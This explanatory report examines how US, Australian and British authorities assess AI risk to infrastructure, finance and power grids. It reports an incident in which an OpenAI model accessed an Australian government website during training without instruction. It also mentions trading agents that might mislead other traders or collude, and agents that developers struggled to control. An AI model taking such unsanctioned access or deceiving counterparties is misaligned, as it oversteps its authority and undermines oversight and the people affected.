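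| Failure | Cost if it happens | Adviser A: chance per year | Expected yearly loss | Adviser B: chance per year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI to break into the control room | $200 million | 1 in 1,000 | $0.2 million | 1 in 50 | $4 million |
| An AI assistant gives bad advice in a storm | $50 million | 1 in 100 | $0.5 million | 1 in 200 | $0.25 million |
| An AI billing service fails | $2 million | 1 in 2 | $1 million | 1 in 10 | $0.2 million |

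Adviser A would protect the billing service first and the control room last, and adviser B would do the reverse. An assessment that gives the cost of each failure but not its likelihood cannot show which adviser is right. A reader would probably rank the failures by cost, in effect assuming that all three are equally likely.

However, the company does not need exact figures. A break-in costs 100 times as much as a billing failure, so preventing the break-in is the better purchase unless it is more than 100 times less likely. A security specialist who refuses to give a yearly chance of a break-in may still be willing to judge whether it is that unlikely. Similarly, if protecting the control room costs $1 million a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of a $200 million break-in is above 1 in 200. Agencies could have asked for such judgements even in 90 days.

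### Can anyone estimate the likelihood of an event with no history?

CISA officials told GAO that the historical data were limited and might remain so. Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) reports that Australia's cyber security centre responded to 1,524 incidents in the year to mid-2026 and that none led to a denial of essential systems, but such a record proves little about the risk.

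That sounds reassuring, but suppose such failures happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of a year without any is:

P(no failures) = *e*^(−*r*)

When *r* is 3, the chance of a clean year is about 5%. So by the usual 95% standard, one clean year rules out only rates above three a year. Ten clean years would lower that limit to 0.3 a year. Showing that a failure happens less than once a century would take about 300 clean years in which nothing relevant changed.

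Insurers deal with rare events by pooling data. If 100 hospitals each go three years without a certain failure, they provide 300 hospital-years of evidence. But pooling assumes that the hospitals fail independently. If they all rely on one AI supplier, they provide only three years of evidence about whether that supplier will collapse. Pooling therefore doesn't work for common-mode failures, which are among the best reasons to worry about AI in infrastructure.

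Near misses are more useful. Of the Australian incidents, 576 targeted the federal government or critical infrastructure, and one of these was serious enough for the authorities to class it as "extensive". An analyst can use such counts to estimate the early steps of a chain of events and rely on judgement only for the last step, from an extensive incident to a loss of service. But one extensive incident is very little evidence. The counts also combine attacks with and without AI, and omit any that didn't come to the authorities' attention. The 576 incidents were a 25% increase from 461 the year before, so any estimate would need frequent revision.

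Officials have to spend the budget with or without an estimate of likelihood. A rough range, with its reasons written down, at least gives them an estimate that others can correct. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving likelihood out, because an official who reads "1 in 1,000" may forget that it began as someone's guess, and a false number can do more harm than an admitted gap.

### What operators said about guidance and incidents

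CSET held its workshop in June 2024, a few months after the agencies finished their assessments. It brought together officials, researchers and people from the communications, information technology, water, energy and financial services sectors, but not from health care. Microsoft helped pay for the event, and the participants' views may not represent their sectors, but their complaints help explain why the agencies had so little data.

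One problem was that operators had no clear place to report an AI failure. A water company has rules and established channels for reporting a criminal break-in to its network, but it may have nobody to tell if its AI forecasts are wrong for a week and no attacker is involved. Crichton and colleagues found that operators were unsure what counted as an AI incident and how serious one had to be to report. Participants widely agreed that sharing information about such failures would help, but disagreed about whether to require formal reports or rely on informal channels such as public incident databases. The CSET team suggested that the sectors consider a central body to analyse AI safety and security problems from all of them.

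Operators also had too much guidance and no order in which to follow it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, publishes separate frameworks for AI risk, cybersecurity and privacy. Operators also face international standards, other federal principles, and state and European Union laws. The frameworks are organized differently, so NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks each have a section on protective measures, but its AI framework has no equivalent. Each document recommends many practices, and participants said that even large companies found the combined list a burden. A small utility needs to know which few practices to adopt first, and a government that has not estimated the utility's risks will struggle to advise it.

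Inside companies, responsibility for AI risk was often unclear. One participant called it a "hot potato" that executives passed to one another. Companies most often split the job or added it to someone's existing role, usually the chief data officer's.

The difficulty is greater because infrastructure operators are used to rules that they either meet or break, such as a limit on a contaminant in drinking water. An AI system gives the right answer with some probability, so its operator has to decide how often it may be wrong and what happens when it is. An operator that has only worked from a checklist may find that decision as unfamiliar as the agencies did.

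### Assessments on hold

CISA issued a better template in August 2024, asking agencies to connect mitigations to particular uses of AI and to quantify risks, for instance as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still did not fully address likelihood, and neither did a DHS framework published that November. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to close the gaps and promised further guidance by 31 March 2025.

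President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. In March, Executive Order 14239 began a review of federal preparedness policy. DHS told GAO that the review had paused National Security Memorandum 22, the 2024 policy under which agencies manage risks to infrastructure, and that no sector-specific risk assessments could go ahead until the review ended. As of July 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with a target date of 31 March 2027, two years after the original one.

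Even if DHS meets that date, more than three years will have passed since the agencies submitted their first assessments. The technology has changed a lot since then. In 2024, Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology and described AI agents as "still nascent". The White House has since promised a National Risk Register that is supposed to quantify risks. The 2024 assessments can provide lists of uses and mitigations for it, but almost no likelihoods.

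### Australia adds AI to its existing hazards

Australia's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), part of the Department of Home Affairs, instead reviews all the main threats to infrastructure together each year. Its *Critical Infrastructure Annual Risk Review* (2025) has chapters on cyber and information hazards, supply chains, physical threats, natural hazards and personnel, and a section on how sectors depend on one another, but no chapter on AI. An analyst using this layout would ask how AI changes each of these hazards, such as whether a new AI supplier makes a port's supply chain more fragile. Pollock (2025) reported in *Reliance on third-party providers highlighted as major critical infrastructure risk* that the cyber chapter already included reliance on third-party providers.

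*Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reports that the next edition, CISC's 2026 review, raised AI from an "emerging technology risk" to a "dominant threat multiplier" for sectors that include energy, banking and health. CISC now also counts false information as an infrastructure risk, because people who distrust the authorities may ignore them in an emergency.

"Multiplier" is a good description of how AI affects an existing hazard, but operators also need to know the size of the effect. A water company might bring forward some planned repairs if AI doubles the chance of a successful attack, but might disconnect equipment from the internet altogether if AI raises it twentyfold. Mills notes that the review gives no figure even for how fast AI can produce new malicious software. Australia's approach lets operators compare AI with floods and break-ins, but it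 still uses the word "dominant" where the comparison needs a number.

An incident in 2026 tested both countries' categories. Mills reports that in June an OpenAI model got into an Australian government website during training, without being told to, and that the Australian authorities did not learn of this until September. The incident affected Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, and led to the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* by the prime minister's department (PM&C). It does not fit easily into CISA's scheme, because there was no human attacker and the AI did not belong to the agency it reached. It could count as a failure of design, but an assessment of how a sector uses AI would not have found it, since Services Australia could be exposed to the model without using it.

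The three-month delay also shows that the reporting problem CSET heard about in 2024 extends to AI developers. The rapid review has a chapter on reporting obligations. Mills writes that a national framework of October 2026 already requires infrastructure operators to report AI threats, but does not name the law or say what they must report. Mills also describes the framework as a response to the 2026 review but dates the review later, so the claim needs some caution. In any case, a duty on operators would not have required OpenAI to report anything.

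Other Australian rules are more definite. *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules* (Gliddon, 2026) reports that from 2027 operators of certain assets must identify and reduce a range of risks, including those from their use of AI. The rules cover electricity, gas, water and freight, among others, but not hospitals or banks. The operators, who know their own equipment, do the assessments, but the government would still have to combine their answers to see whether many of them depend on the same supplier.

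It would also need a way to tell whether services were becoming more robust. Xinhua's *Australia lacks national measure of critical infrastructure resilience* (2026) covered a report that the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering prepared with Fortinet, which sells cyber security products. The report called for a national assessment of how infrastructure systems depend on one another, and proposed measuring how long outages last, how quickly services recover and how often failures cascade. These would be lagging indicators, and none would show whether AI had played a part unless investigators also recorded the cause of each outage.

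## How do financial authorities analyse and measure AI risk?

Financial regulators mostly start with the ways banks and markets fail, then ask how AI could make each failure more likely. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board named four vulnerabilities that AI could worsen: dependence on a few outside suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyber risk, and weak models or governance. It proposed indicators for all four in October 2025, at the request of South Africa's G20 presidency. The indicators for supplier dependence are reasonably direct, but the board could offer only proxies for correlated behaviour and had no specific indicator for AI systems that pursue the wrong aims.

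### How each vulnerability could become a crisis

If a dozen banks use the same outside AI service to screen payments for fraud and it stops working, each bank must either hold its customers' payments or release them unchecked. If most banks hold them, wages arrive late, and companies waiting for money have to borrow or miss payments of their own. An outage at one bank would inconvenience its customers, but when many banks hold payments at once, the shortage of cash reaches companies and banks that never used the service.

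Banks may not know that they share a supplier. The Financial Stability Board describes five layers behind a generative AI tool: computer chips, cloud computing, training data, the pre-trained model, and the application that staff see. A bank may have a contract only for the application, but a failure of the underlying model or cloud service would still affect it.

Correlated behaviour can cause a crisis even if every firm's AI works as intended. Funds that use similar models and data may all interpret bad news the same way and sell at the same time. Prices then fall further than the news warrants, and funds that invested borrowed money have to sell more to repay their lenders.

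The speed of selling can matter more than the amount. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* compares two episodes in the market for gilts (British government bonds), neither of which the Bank attributes to AI. In autumn 2022, pension funds and insurers sold gilts within a single week, and the market broke down badly enough for the Bank to intervene. In spring 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as much, but over a month, so the weekly pace was roughly half that of 2022, and the market kept functioning. AI could cause trouble like that of 2022 if it led investors who would have sold over a month to sell in the same week.

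A cyber attack is most dangerous to the financial system when it spreads through software that many firms share, or when nobody can tell how far it has spread. Customers of an unaffected bank may then withdraw their money as a precaution. The Financial Stability Board adds that financial firms' own AI gives attackers more targets, because it uses large amounts of data and connects to outside systems in new ways.

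Weak models can go unnoticed for longer. Suppose several lenders approve loans with AI models trained on years of low unemployment. The models underestimate how many borrowers will default in a recession, but nobody notices, because the models' reasoning is hard to follow and the loans perform well at first. Each lender looks sound until a recession reveals all the bad loans at once. Language models' written answers are even harder to check than numerical forecasts. The board also worries that, because these tools are easy to get, firms will adopt them before setting rules for their use.

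Outsiders can also use AI to deceive. A convincing false report that a bank is insolvent could start a run on it, and AI-generated identities could make fraud cheaper. The board suggests counting cases of each and watching customer complaints for early signs.

### Direct and proxy indicators

The Financial Stability Board distinguishes direct indicators from proxies in only two areas, AI adoption and correlated behaviour. The table extends this distinction to the Board's other suggestions.

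| Vulnerability | Direct indicators | Proxy indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party dependency | Critical AI services that rely on one supplier or closely connected suppliers; systemically important firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI; time and cost of switching supplier | Share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers; relative cost and performance of rival services; incidents at AI suppliers |
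| Correlated behaviour | None available | Number of firms using each common model or its training data; statistical links between AI adoption and price movements; how autonomously AI acts in key markets |
| Cyber risk | Security flaws found in firms' AI applications | AI-related attacks on the sector; other AI incidents inside firms and at their suppliers; use of AI for defence |
| Models and governance | Supervisors' findings of weak AI risk management | AI's share of all the models a firm uses; degree of automated decision-making |
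| Fraud and disinformation | None proposed | AI-assisted fraud cases; false stories that influence investors; customer complaints |

The share of AI applications from outside suppliers is a proxy because it weights every application equally. A bank that buys 20 tools for writing meeting notes could have a higher share than one that buys only its fraud screening, although losing the fraud screening would do far more damage.

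Direct indicators can mislead too, if the effort put into finding problems changes. Suppose supervisors inspect 20 banks and record 40 weaknesses, then inspect 40 banks the next year and record 60. The total has risen by half, but the average per bank has fallen from 2 to 1.5. Counts of cyber incidents, which are lagging indicators, similarly rise when firms get better at noticing attacks.

### Counting suppliers that share a model

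Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

With shares in per cent, a single supplier scores 100², or 10,000, while a hundred equal suppliers score 100. Suppose three vendors sell AI tools to banks and have shares of 40, 30 and 30%:

40² + 30² + 30² = 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400

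Suppose all three vendors resell the same model under their own brands. The banks can still choose among three contracts, but a failure of the model would hit all the vendors' customers, so the true figure for this risk is 10,000. If only the largest vendor and one of the smaller ones shared a model, the figure would be 70² + 30², or 5,800.

The 3,400 is still the right figure for the risk that one vendor goes bankrupt. Regulators therefore need a separate index for each layer of the supply chain, but data for the deeper layers are hard to get. They generally survey financial firms, not AI suppliers, many of which are outside their authority. The Financial Stability Board suggests using what banks learn about these dependencies when they vet their suppliers.

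The UK publishes some of the best data of any country, because the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, survey firms about AI every two years. In the 2024 survey, the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of the suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that in the latest survey, published in October 2026, the top three providers of cloud and computing services had 79% of the relationships that firms reported.

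The same top-three share can reflect very different levels of concentration. If the three cloud providers were equal in size and all the others were tiny, the index would be about 2,080. If one of the three had nearly all of the 79%, it would be about 6,240. The survey also counts relationships, so a bank that runs everything on one provider counts the same as a bank that only stores old files there.

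The survey does contain a sign that outside AI is moving into more important work. Third parties supplied 33% of AI systems in 2024 and 35% of those that firms rated "highly material", so outside systems were about as likely as in-house ones to be important. By 2026, according to DIGIT, third parties supplied 39% of all systems but 53% of the highly material ones. To see what this means, imagine 1,000 systems, of which 100 are highly material:

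| | All systems | Highly material | Share that is highly material |
|---|---|---|---|
| From third parties | 390 | 53 | 13.6% |
| In-house | 610 | 47 | 7.7% |

A third-party system was thus about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material, compared with 1.1 times in 2024. This ratio does not depend on the number of highly material systems. Firms rate materiality themselves, and the regulators caution that different firms answered in different years, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. But the overall share of third-party systems rose by only six percentage points, so a regulator who watched only that figure would have missed most of the shift.

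A concentrated market is less dangerous if customers can switch quickly. A bank that can move its fraud screening to a second model within an hour may be safer than one that has ten suppliers to choose from but needs six months to switch. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities examine ease of switching in depth. It also warns that a firm with too many suppliers may struggle to manage them, so a lower concentration index is not always an improvement.

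Some developers publish their models' parameters, which lets a bank run these "open-weight" models on its own computers. This reduces the bank's dependence on a supplier and improves the indicators for third-party dependency, but it does not make correlated behaviour less likely. If 50 banks each ran a copy of the same model, they would all keep working through an outage at the developer, but they might still all sell in response to the same news.

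### Why correlated behaviour has no direct indicator

A direct indicator would have to measure how AI models interact in a market, or come from a stress test of such interactions. The Financial Stability Board found in 2025 that neither was available.

Trading data show who sold and when, but not why. If ten funds sell after a bad inflation figure, they may have used the same model, or their analysts may each have drawn the same sensible conclusion. To isolate AI's effect, a regulator would need to know how the funds would have traded without it. Firms disclose little about the AI they use, and the relationships between prices change over time, so a statistical link is easy to misread. The board also found little empirical evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect markets.

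*Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao that the Financial Stability Board cites, examines what happened in stock markets when ChatGPT went down. Comparing investors who choose to use AI with those who don't is unreliable because the two groups differ in many other ways. Studying outages helps avoid this problem because an outage takes the tool away from all its users at once, usually for reasons unrelated to shares. The paper found robust associations between outages and trading volume, the variance of returns, and bid-ask spreads, which are the gaps between the prices at which dealers buy and sell.

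This suggests that enough investors relied on ChatGPT for its absence to show up in market data. It does not show that ChatGPT made them behave alike, because investors who used it to reach opposite conclusions would also trade differently without it. A test for herding would have to check whether investors were less likely to be on the same side of a trade during outages. Outages may also be more common when demand is heavy, which could coincide with busy news days, and the method will detect less as investors learn to switch to a rival chatbot.

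The Bank of England is trying to produce the missing evidence by simulating markets. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts to learn when AI trading agents might herd and so worsen a crisis. The work could also explore whether giving the agents different objectives would prevent herding. In Project Logos, which the Bank of England runs with the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm, researchers observe language models acting as portfolio managers.

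In a simulation, researchers can compare agents that use the same model with agents that use different ones, which real markets do not allow. For instance, they could show the same bad news to 100 agents built on one model and 100 built on ten different models. If 85 of the first group and 55 of the second sold (these figures are invented), sharing a model would have added 30 percentage points to the proportion that sold. This difference would measure correlated behaviour directly, but it would hold only for the models and instructions in the experiment. Real funds add their own data and limits, and a new version of a model may behave differently.

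Regulators would also need to know how many real firms let AI trade. In the 2026 British survey, 105 firms answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT reports that 80% of them had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. These figures are reassuring about 2026, but they count a small broker the same as a large bank, so the two firms could account for very little trading or a great deal of it.

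Trading agents could collude as well as herd. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned about collusion in November. For example, agents that quote prices for rival dealers might each learn that undercutting the other lowers both their profits, and stop competing without any agreement between the dealers. A measure of how many firms sell at the same time would not detect such collusion.

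### AI systems that pursue the wrong aims

The Financial Stability Board calls an AI system "misaligned" when its aims, outputs or decisions depart from the standards its developers or users intended. For instance, a trading agent told to maximise profit might learn to mislead other traders, although its owner wanted it to obey the law.

The board found it hard to identify a specific indicator because the problem is new and complex, and firms lack well-developed methods for finding or correcting misaligned systems. It suggested looking at firms' model inventories, particularly the share of critical AI systems that are not set up to stay within legal, regulatory and ethical limits. But calculating that share requires knowing which systems are misaligned, so a bank with poor tests could honestly report 0%.

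Regulators can at least ask whether firms check their AI systems. In the 2026 British survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Only about half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and a similar share reported periodic reviews, according to DIGIT. These figures are proxies for AI risk, but the gap between having a policy and checking a system is informative, and supervisors can verify both.

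Companies are starting to experiment with AI agents in payments. The Bank of England cites the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) concern that AI systems work with probabilities, while payment systems need definite and predictable results. If agents made 10 million payments a day and handled 99.9% of them correctly, 10,000 a day would still be wrong. Someone would have to reverse each one, find the money to cover it in the meantime, and decide who was liable.

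### What regulators actually collect

The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on how widely financial firms use AI, most often by surveying the firms. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Only a few had data on correlated behaviour.

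Even an annual survey is slow to show changes in AI use. Suppose a regulator sends out its questions each January and publishes the results that October. If a new model comes out in February and half the banks adopt it by summer, it will first appear in the published figures 20 months after its release. With a survey every two years, the delay can be 32 months.

The answers are also hard to compare. Participation is usually voluntary, so the firms that reply may not be typical. Some banks classify a model they bought and then modified as "third-party", while others classify it as "internally developed", so two banks that each ran one such model could report third-party shares of 100% and 0%. Authorities told the board that a few well-chosen questions might work better than a long questionnaire. One had already achieved a very high response rate with simple questions.

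Public data are cheaper and sometimes available sooner. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI and whether they plan to within six months, though its coverage of the largest financial firms is uneven. Patent filings are another proxy. The largest American banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, but AI's share of their filings had levelled off over the three years before the board's report. A regulator who looked only at patents might have concluded that interest in AI had stalled, yet the Census Bureau's figures showed a sharp rise in AI use among lenders in 2025. The board recommends looking at several such indicators together.

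European authorities have used similar methods. The European Securities and Markets Authority counted mentions of AI in investment funds' regulatory and marketing documents. This count is easy to repeat, but it may reflect what funds want investors to hear more than how they trade. In the first half of 2025, four Italian authorities surveyed all the financial-market participants they supervise, with help from the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Switzerland's financial regulator found in 2024 that more than 90% of the respondents using AI had chatbots from AI companies, and that many smaller institutions got all their AI applications from outside providers. Such work mainly measures exposure. In 2024, the European Central Bank discussed the danger of herding, but the European surveys that the Financial Stability Board describes do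 not measure it.

### Parliament's criticism and the Bank of England's reply

The House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. The committee wanted the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed for AI-driven market shocks. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring their services to financial firms under regulators' oversight.

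In her reply of 1 April 2026, Breeden rejected the criticism. She said the Bank was monitoring AI in firms' core decisions, in markets and among suppliers, as well as its use by attackers. These areas closely match the Financial Stability Board's list. The Bank's evidence suggested that financial firms were not yet using generative AI or agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but Breeden expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly". Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) focused on the herding simulations, but the Bank was also analysing economic scenarios and working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests.

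The reply shows that the Bank was already doing some work, but it is stronger on research than on testing firms. A model can show how a shock might spread among simulated traders, but not whether a particular bank could keep making payments without its AI supplier. Breeden gave no date for a test that would show this.

The committee had the stronger argument about suppliers. More than a year after the regime for critical third parties began, Breeden acknowledged that the Treasury had not designated any, and said officials were still gathering evidence. In July the Bank of England was still stressing the need to put the regime into operation. Until the regime is operating, British regulators will depend largely on banks for information about what happens inside the banks' suppliers.

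Breeden's position changed within three months. In April she described the Bank's rules as "technology-agnostic", meaning that they apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and said the Bank was keeping this approach under review. In *Agents of change*, delivered at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal in late June, Breeden (2026) urged central bankers to ensure that the next technological surprise did not become a test of financial stability. *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reported her view that agents reacting in unison might require new regulation. The security news site teiss described this as the first time she had signalled a need for rules specific to AI, and quoted her as saying that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

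### Cyber risk moves to the front

By July 2026 the Bank of England considered cyber risk the most immediate concern from frontier AI, mainly because the newest models had become much better at finding software flaws. In its survey of financial firms for the first half of the year, 82% of respondents had named cyber attack among the five biggest risks to the British financial system before the latest models came out.

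The Bank set out three scenarios. In the most favourable one, defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, and the main burden is a constant stream of repairs, some of which cause outages. In the middle scenario, large firms strengthen their defences, but an attack on a shared supplier, or the supplier's decision to shut down as a precaution, disrupts many firms at once. In the worst case, attackers soon obtain powerful models and the backlog of known but unfixed flaws grows sharply. Disruption could then spread through payments, trading and settlement (the final exchange of money and securities).

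That backlog would be useful to measure because it is both a direct and a leading indicator. The cyber indicators that the Financial Stability Board proposed nine months earlier mostly cover incidents and attacks, and do not include the backlog. Measuring it would be less useful in the middle scenario, where most firms keep their own backlogs under control but a shared supplier fails anyway. In that scenario, regulators would learn more from the number of critical services that rely on each supplier.

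Fixing one vulnerability can also worsen another. The Bank of England warns that if banks depend on a handful of AI developers to find and fix flaws, those developers become a new source of concentration. A bank's cyber indicators might improve in the same year that it becomes much more dependent on a single AI supplier.

At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The board had begun consulting in June on sound practices for adopting AI, including some related to cyber risk. In the British survey published in October, 57% of firms considered the danger of large-scale, AI-related cyber attacks already high or severe, and 80% expected it to be so in the next one to three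 years, according to DIGIT.

The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) pointed to more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models, and recent incidents in which developers had struggled to control agents acting alone or together. The Bank now saw cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability. Its Financial Policy Committee also examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

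The November report also covered the risk of lending to companies that build AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank's estimate that the largest technology companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. A pension fund that uses no AI could still lose money on those bonds if AI earned less than investors expected. The October 2025 indicators would not detect this risk, because they measure how financial firms use AI and how others use it against them, not how much those firms have lent to the companies that build it.

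## How do power-grid authorities analyse and measure AI risk?

North American grid authorities have so far studied AI mainly as a source of electricity demand. Data centres draw as much power as cities and can stop drawing it in a fraction of a second. In the region run by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, large groups of data centres have dropped off the grid together three times since July 2024. Like the financial regulators, the authorities started from a way their system fails, in this case a sudden loss of demand, which they can measure in megawatts. They have much less data on AI that helps run the grid.

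### What frequency and voltage show

Power lines store almost no electricity, so power stations have to match what customers use from second to second. Most large generators are heavy spinning machines that turn in step with one another. In North America they produce current that alternates at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If customers suddenly use less power, the generators meet less resistance and speed up, which raises the frequency. If a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls then adjust each generator's output until supply and demand match again.

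Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a meter in Florida can detect a sudden loss of supply or demand in Virginia. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, is much more local. Heavily loaded lines lower it, and utilities connect devices called capacitor banks to raise it. If the load suddenly disconnects while the capacitors are still connected, the voltage rises too high. Engineers often express voltage as a fraction of its normal value, or "per unit", so 1.07 per unit on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line is about 246 kV. If frequency or voltage moves too far from normal, equipment can be damaged, or can disconnect to protect itself and make the imbalance worse.

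### How 1,500 megawatts disappeared in July 2024

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grid companies. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, reconstructs what happened on the evening of 10 July 2024:

1. A lightning arrestor, which protects a line from surges, failed on a 230 kV line in the Eastern grid and caused a short circuit. The line's protection system cut it off in 42 milliseconds.
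2. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so automatic switches turned the line back on to see whether this one had cleared. It hadn't. The switches tried three times, mostly from one end of the line and then the other, and the result was six faults in 82 seconds.
3. Each fault pulled the voltage nearby down to between 25 and 40% of normal, for no more than 66 milliseconds.
4. Data centres in the area switched to their backup power. Some returned to the grid as soon as the voltage recovered, but many had controls that counted the dips. A typical setting was three dips in one minute, after which the site stayed on backup until someone reconnected it by hand.
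5. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts (MW) dropped off the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.
6. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 1.07 per unit, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to bring it down.

The six voltage dips lasted 341 milliseconds in total, but they kept a city's worth of demand off the grid for hours. No customer lost power, and NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a dangerous level.

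The protection systems on the line and at the data centres worked correctly. Disconnecting from a grid that has faltered three times in a minute is a sensible precaution for a single data centre, but here the problem arose because many sites disconnected at once. This is close to a common-mode failure, but the sites shared a design habit, which a list of their suppliers might not have revealed.

Backup equipment can also make two data centres with the same demand affect the grid very differently after the same fault. Most sites use batteries that take over briefly and return the load to the grid when the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel that keeps the power flowing while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch these sites back to the grid manually.

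The utility's settings also contributed. If it had spaced its attempts to restore the line more than a minute apart, no more than two dips would have occurred within any one minute, and the typical counter would not have reached three. But longer gaps would also prolong the outage on a line after every brief fault. NERC advises grid companies to consider data centres when they set up automatic switching, but does not recommend a particular delay.

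### A larger loss two years later

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled free of its fitting on one of the utility Dominion Energy's 230 kV lines in Virginia. The protection cleared the fault as designed, but data centres again disconnected from the grid. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, put the loss of demand at about 3,800 MW, the largest PJM had experienced. Grid frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour.

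This time, according to PJM, voltage rose after the first 2,970 MW of load disconnected, and the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The two figures add up to more than the total, and Dominion called its findings preliminary. A planner who had looked only for sites sensitive to low voltage would have missed the second group, which was more than a third as large as the first.

Data centres are also unusually concentrated in Dominion's territory. The utility's two main clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, have peaked at about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, though not necessarily at the same time. A single fault can therefore affect several thousand megawatts of similar equipment.

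### Why the same loss matters more in Texas

The continental United States has three main grids, the Eastern, the Western and the Texas, and each has its own frequency. Engineers describe how strongly a grid resists a change by its *frequency response*, the number of megawatts it takes to move the frequency by a tenth of a hertz. The change in frequency is then roughly:

change in frequency = (load lost ÷ frequency response) × 0.1 Hz

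The Eastern grid's frequency response can be estimated from the July 2024 event. If the frequency started at exactly 60 Hz, losing 1,500 MW of load raised it by 0.047 Hz, which implies a response of about 3,200 MW per 0.1 Hz. The same calculation for July 2026 gives about 4,100 MW per 0.1 Hz. The two figures differ partly because the starting frequency is rarely exactly 60 Hz and because different generators were running. In 2026 the load also disconnected in two waves, which gave the generators some time to adjust.

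NERC requires a minimum response from each grid. For 2017, it was 1,015 MW per 0.1 Hz in the Eastern grid and 381 in Texas. On those minimums, the two losses would have had these effects:

| Load lost | Rise in the Eastern grid | Rise in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 MW | 0.15 Hz | 0.39 Hz |
| 3,800 MW | 0.37 Hz | 1.00 Hz |

The actual rises in the Eastern grid were a third of the table's figures or less, so the table is a poor forecast. NERC designed the minimums for the loss of a power station, and grids usually exceed them. The table is more useful for comparing grids, as the same loss of demand moves the frequency about 2.7 times as far in Texas as in the East. If Texas exceeded its minimum by as much as the Eastern grid did in 2026, a loss of 3,800 MW would have taken it to about 60.25 Hz.

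A loss of that size is becoming more plausible in Texas. Patrick Gravois of ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, told a NERC (2026) conference in February that 5,728 MW of large loads were operating after going through ERCOT's connection process. Another 3,058 MW had permission to switch on, and planners had approved studies for a further 14,123 MW.

Frequency is a weak indicator of local trouble, however. In both events the Eastern grid spread the disturbance over half a continent, so the frequency barely moved while operators near the data centres were dealing with high voltage. The frequency deviation was about twice as large in 2026 as in 2024, but the second wave in 2026 suggests that the difference in seriousness was greater.

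### From a task force to an alert

NERC set up a task force on large loads in August 2024, a month after the first event. In September 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert, which recommends action but does not require it. The *CMEP November 2025 Update Letter* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, attributes the alert to a series of unexpected drops in demand during 2024 and 2025.

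The responses were due in January 2026. NERC (2026) reported that many companies had no specific procedures for large loads, and that many had no process for coordinating protection settings with the other companies involved. Many also said they were waiting for or working with another organisation, usually their regional grid operator.

On 4 May 2026 NERC moved to a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) calls data centres and cryptocurrency mines "computational loads" and sets out seven "essential actions" for grid companies:

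1. Collect detailed data on how each site uses power and reacts to disturbances.
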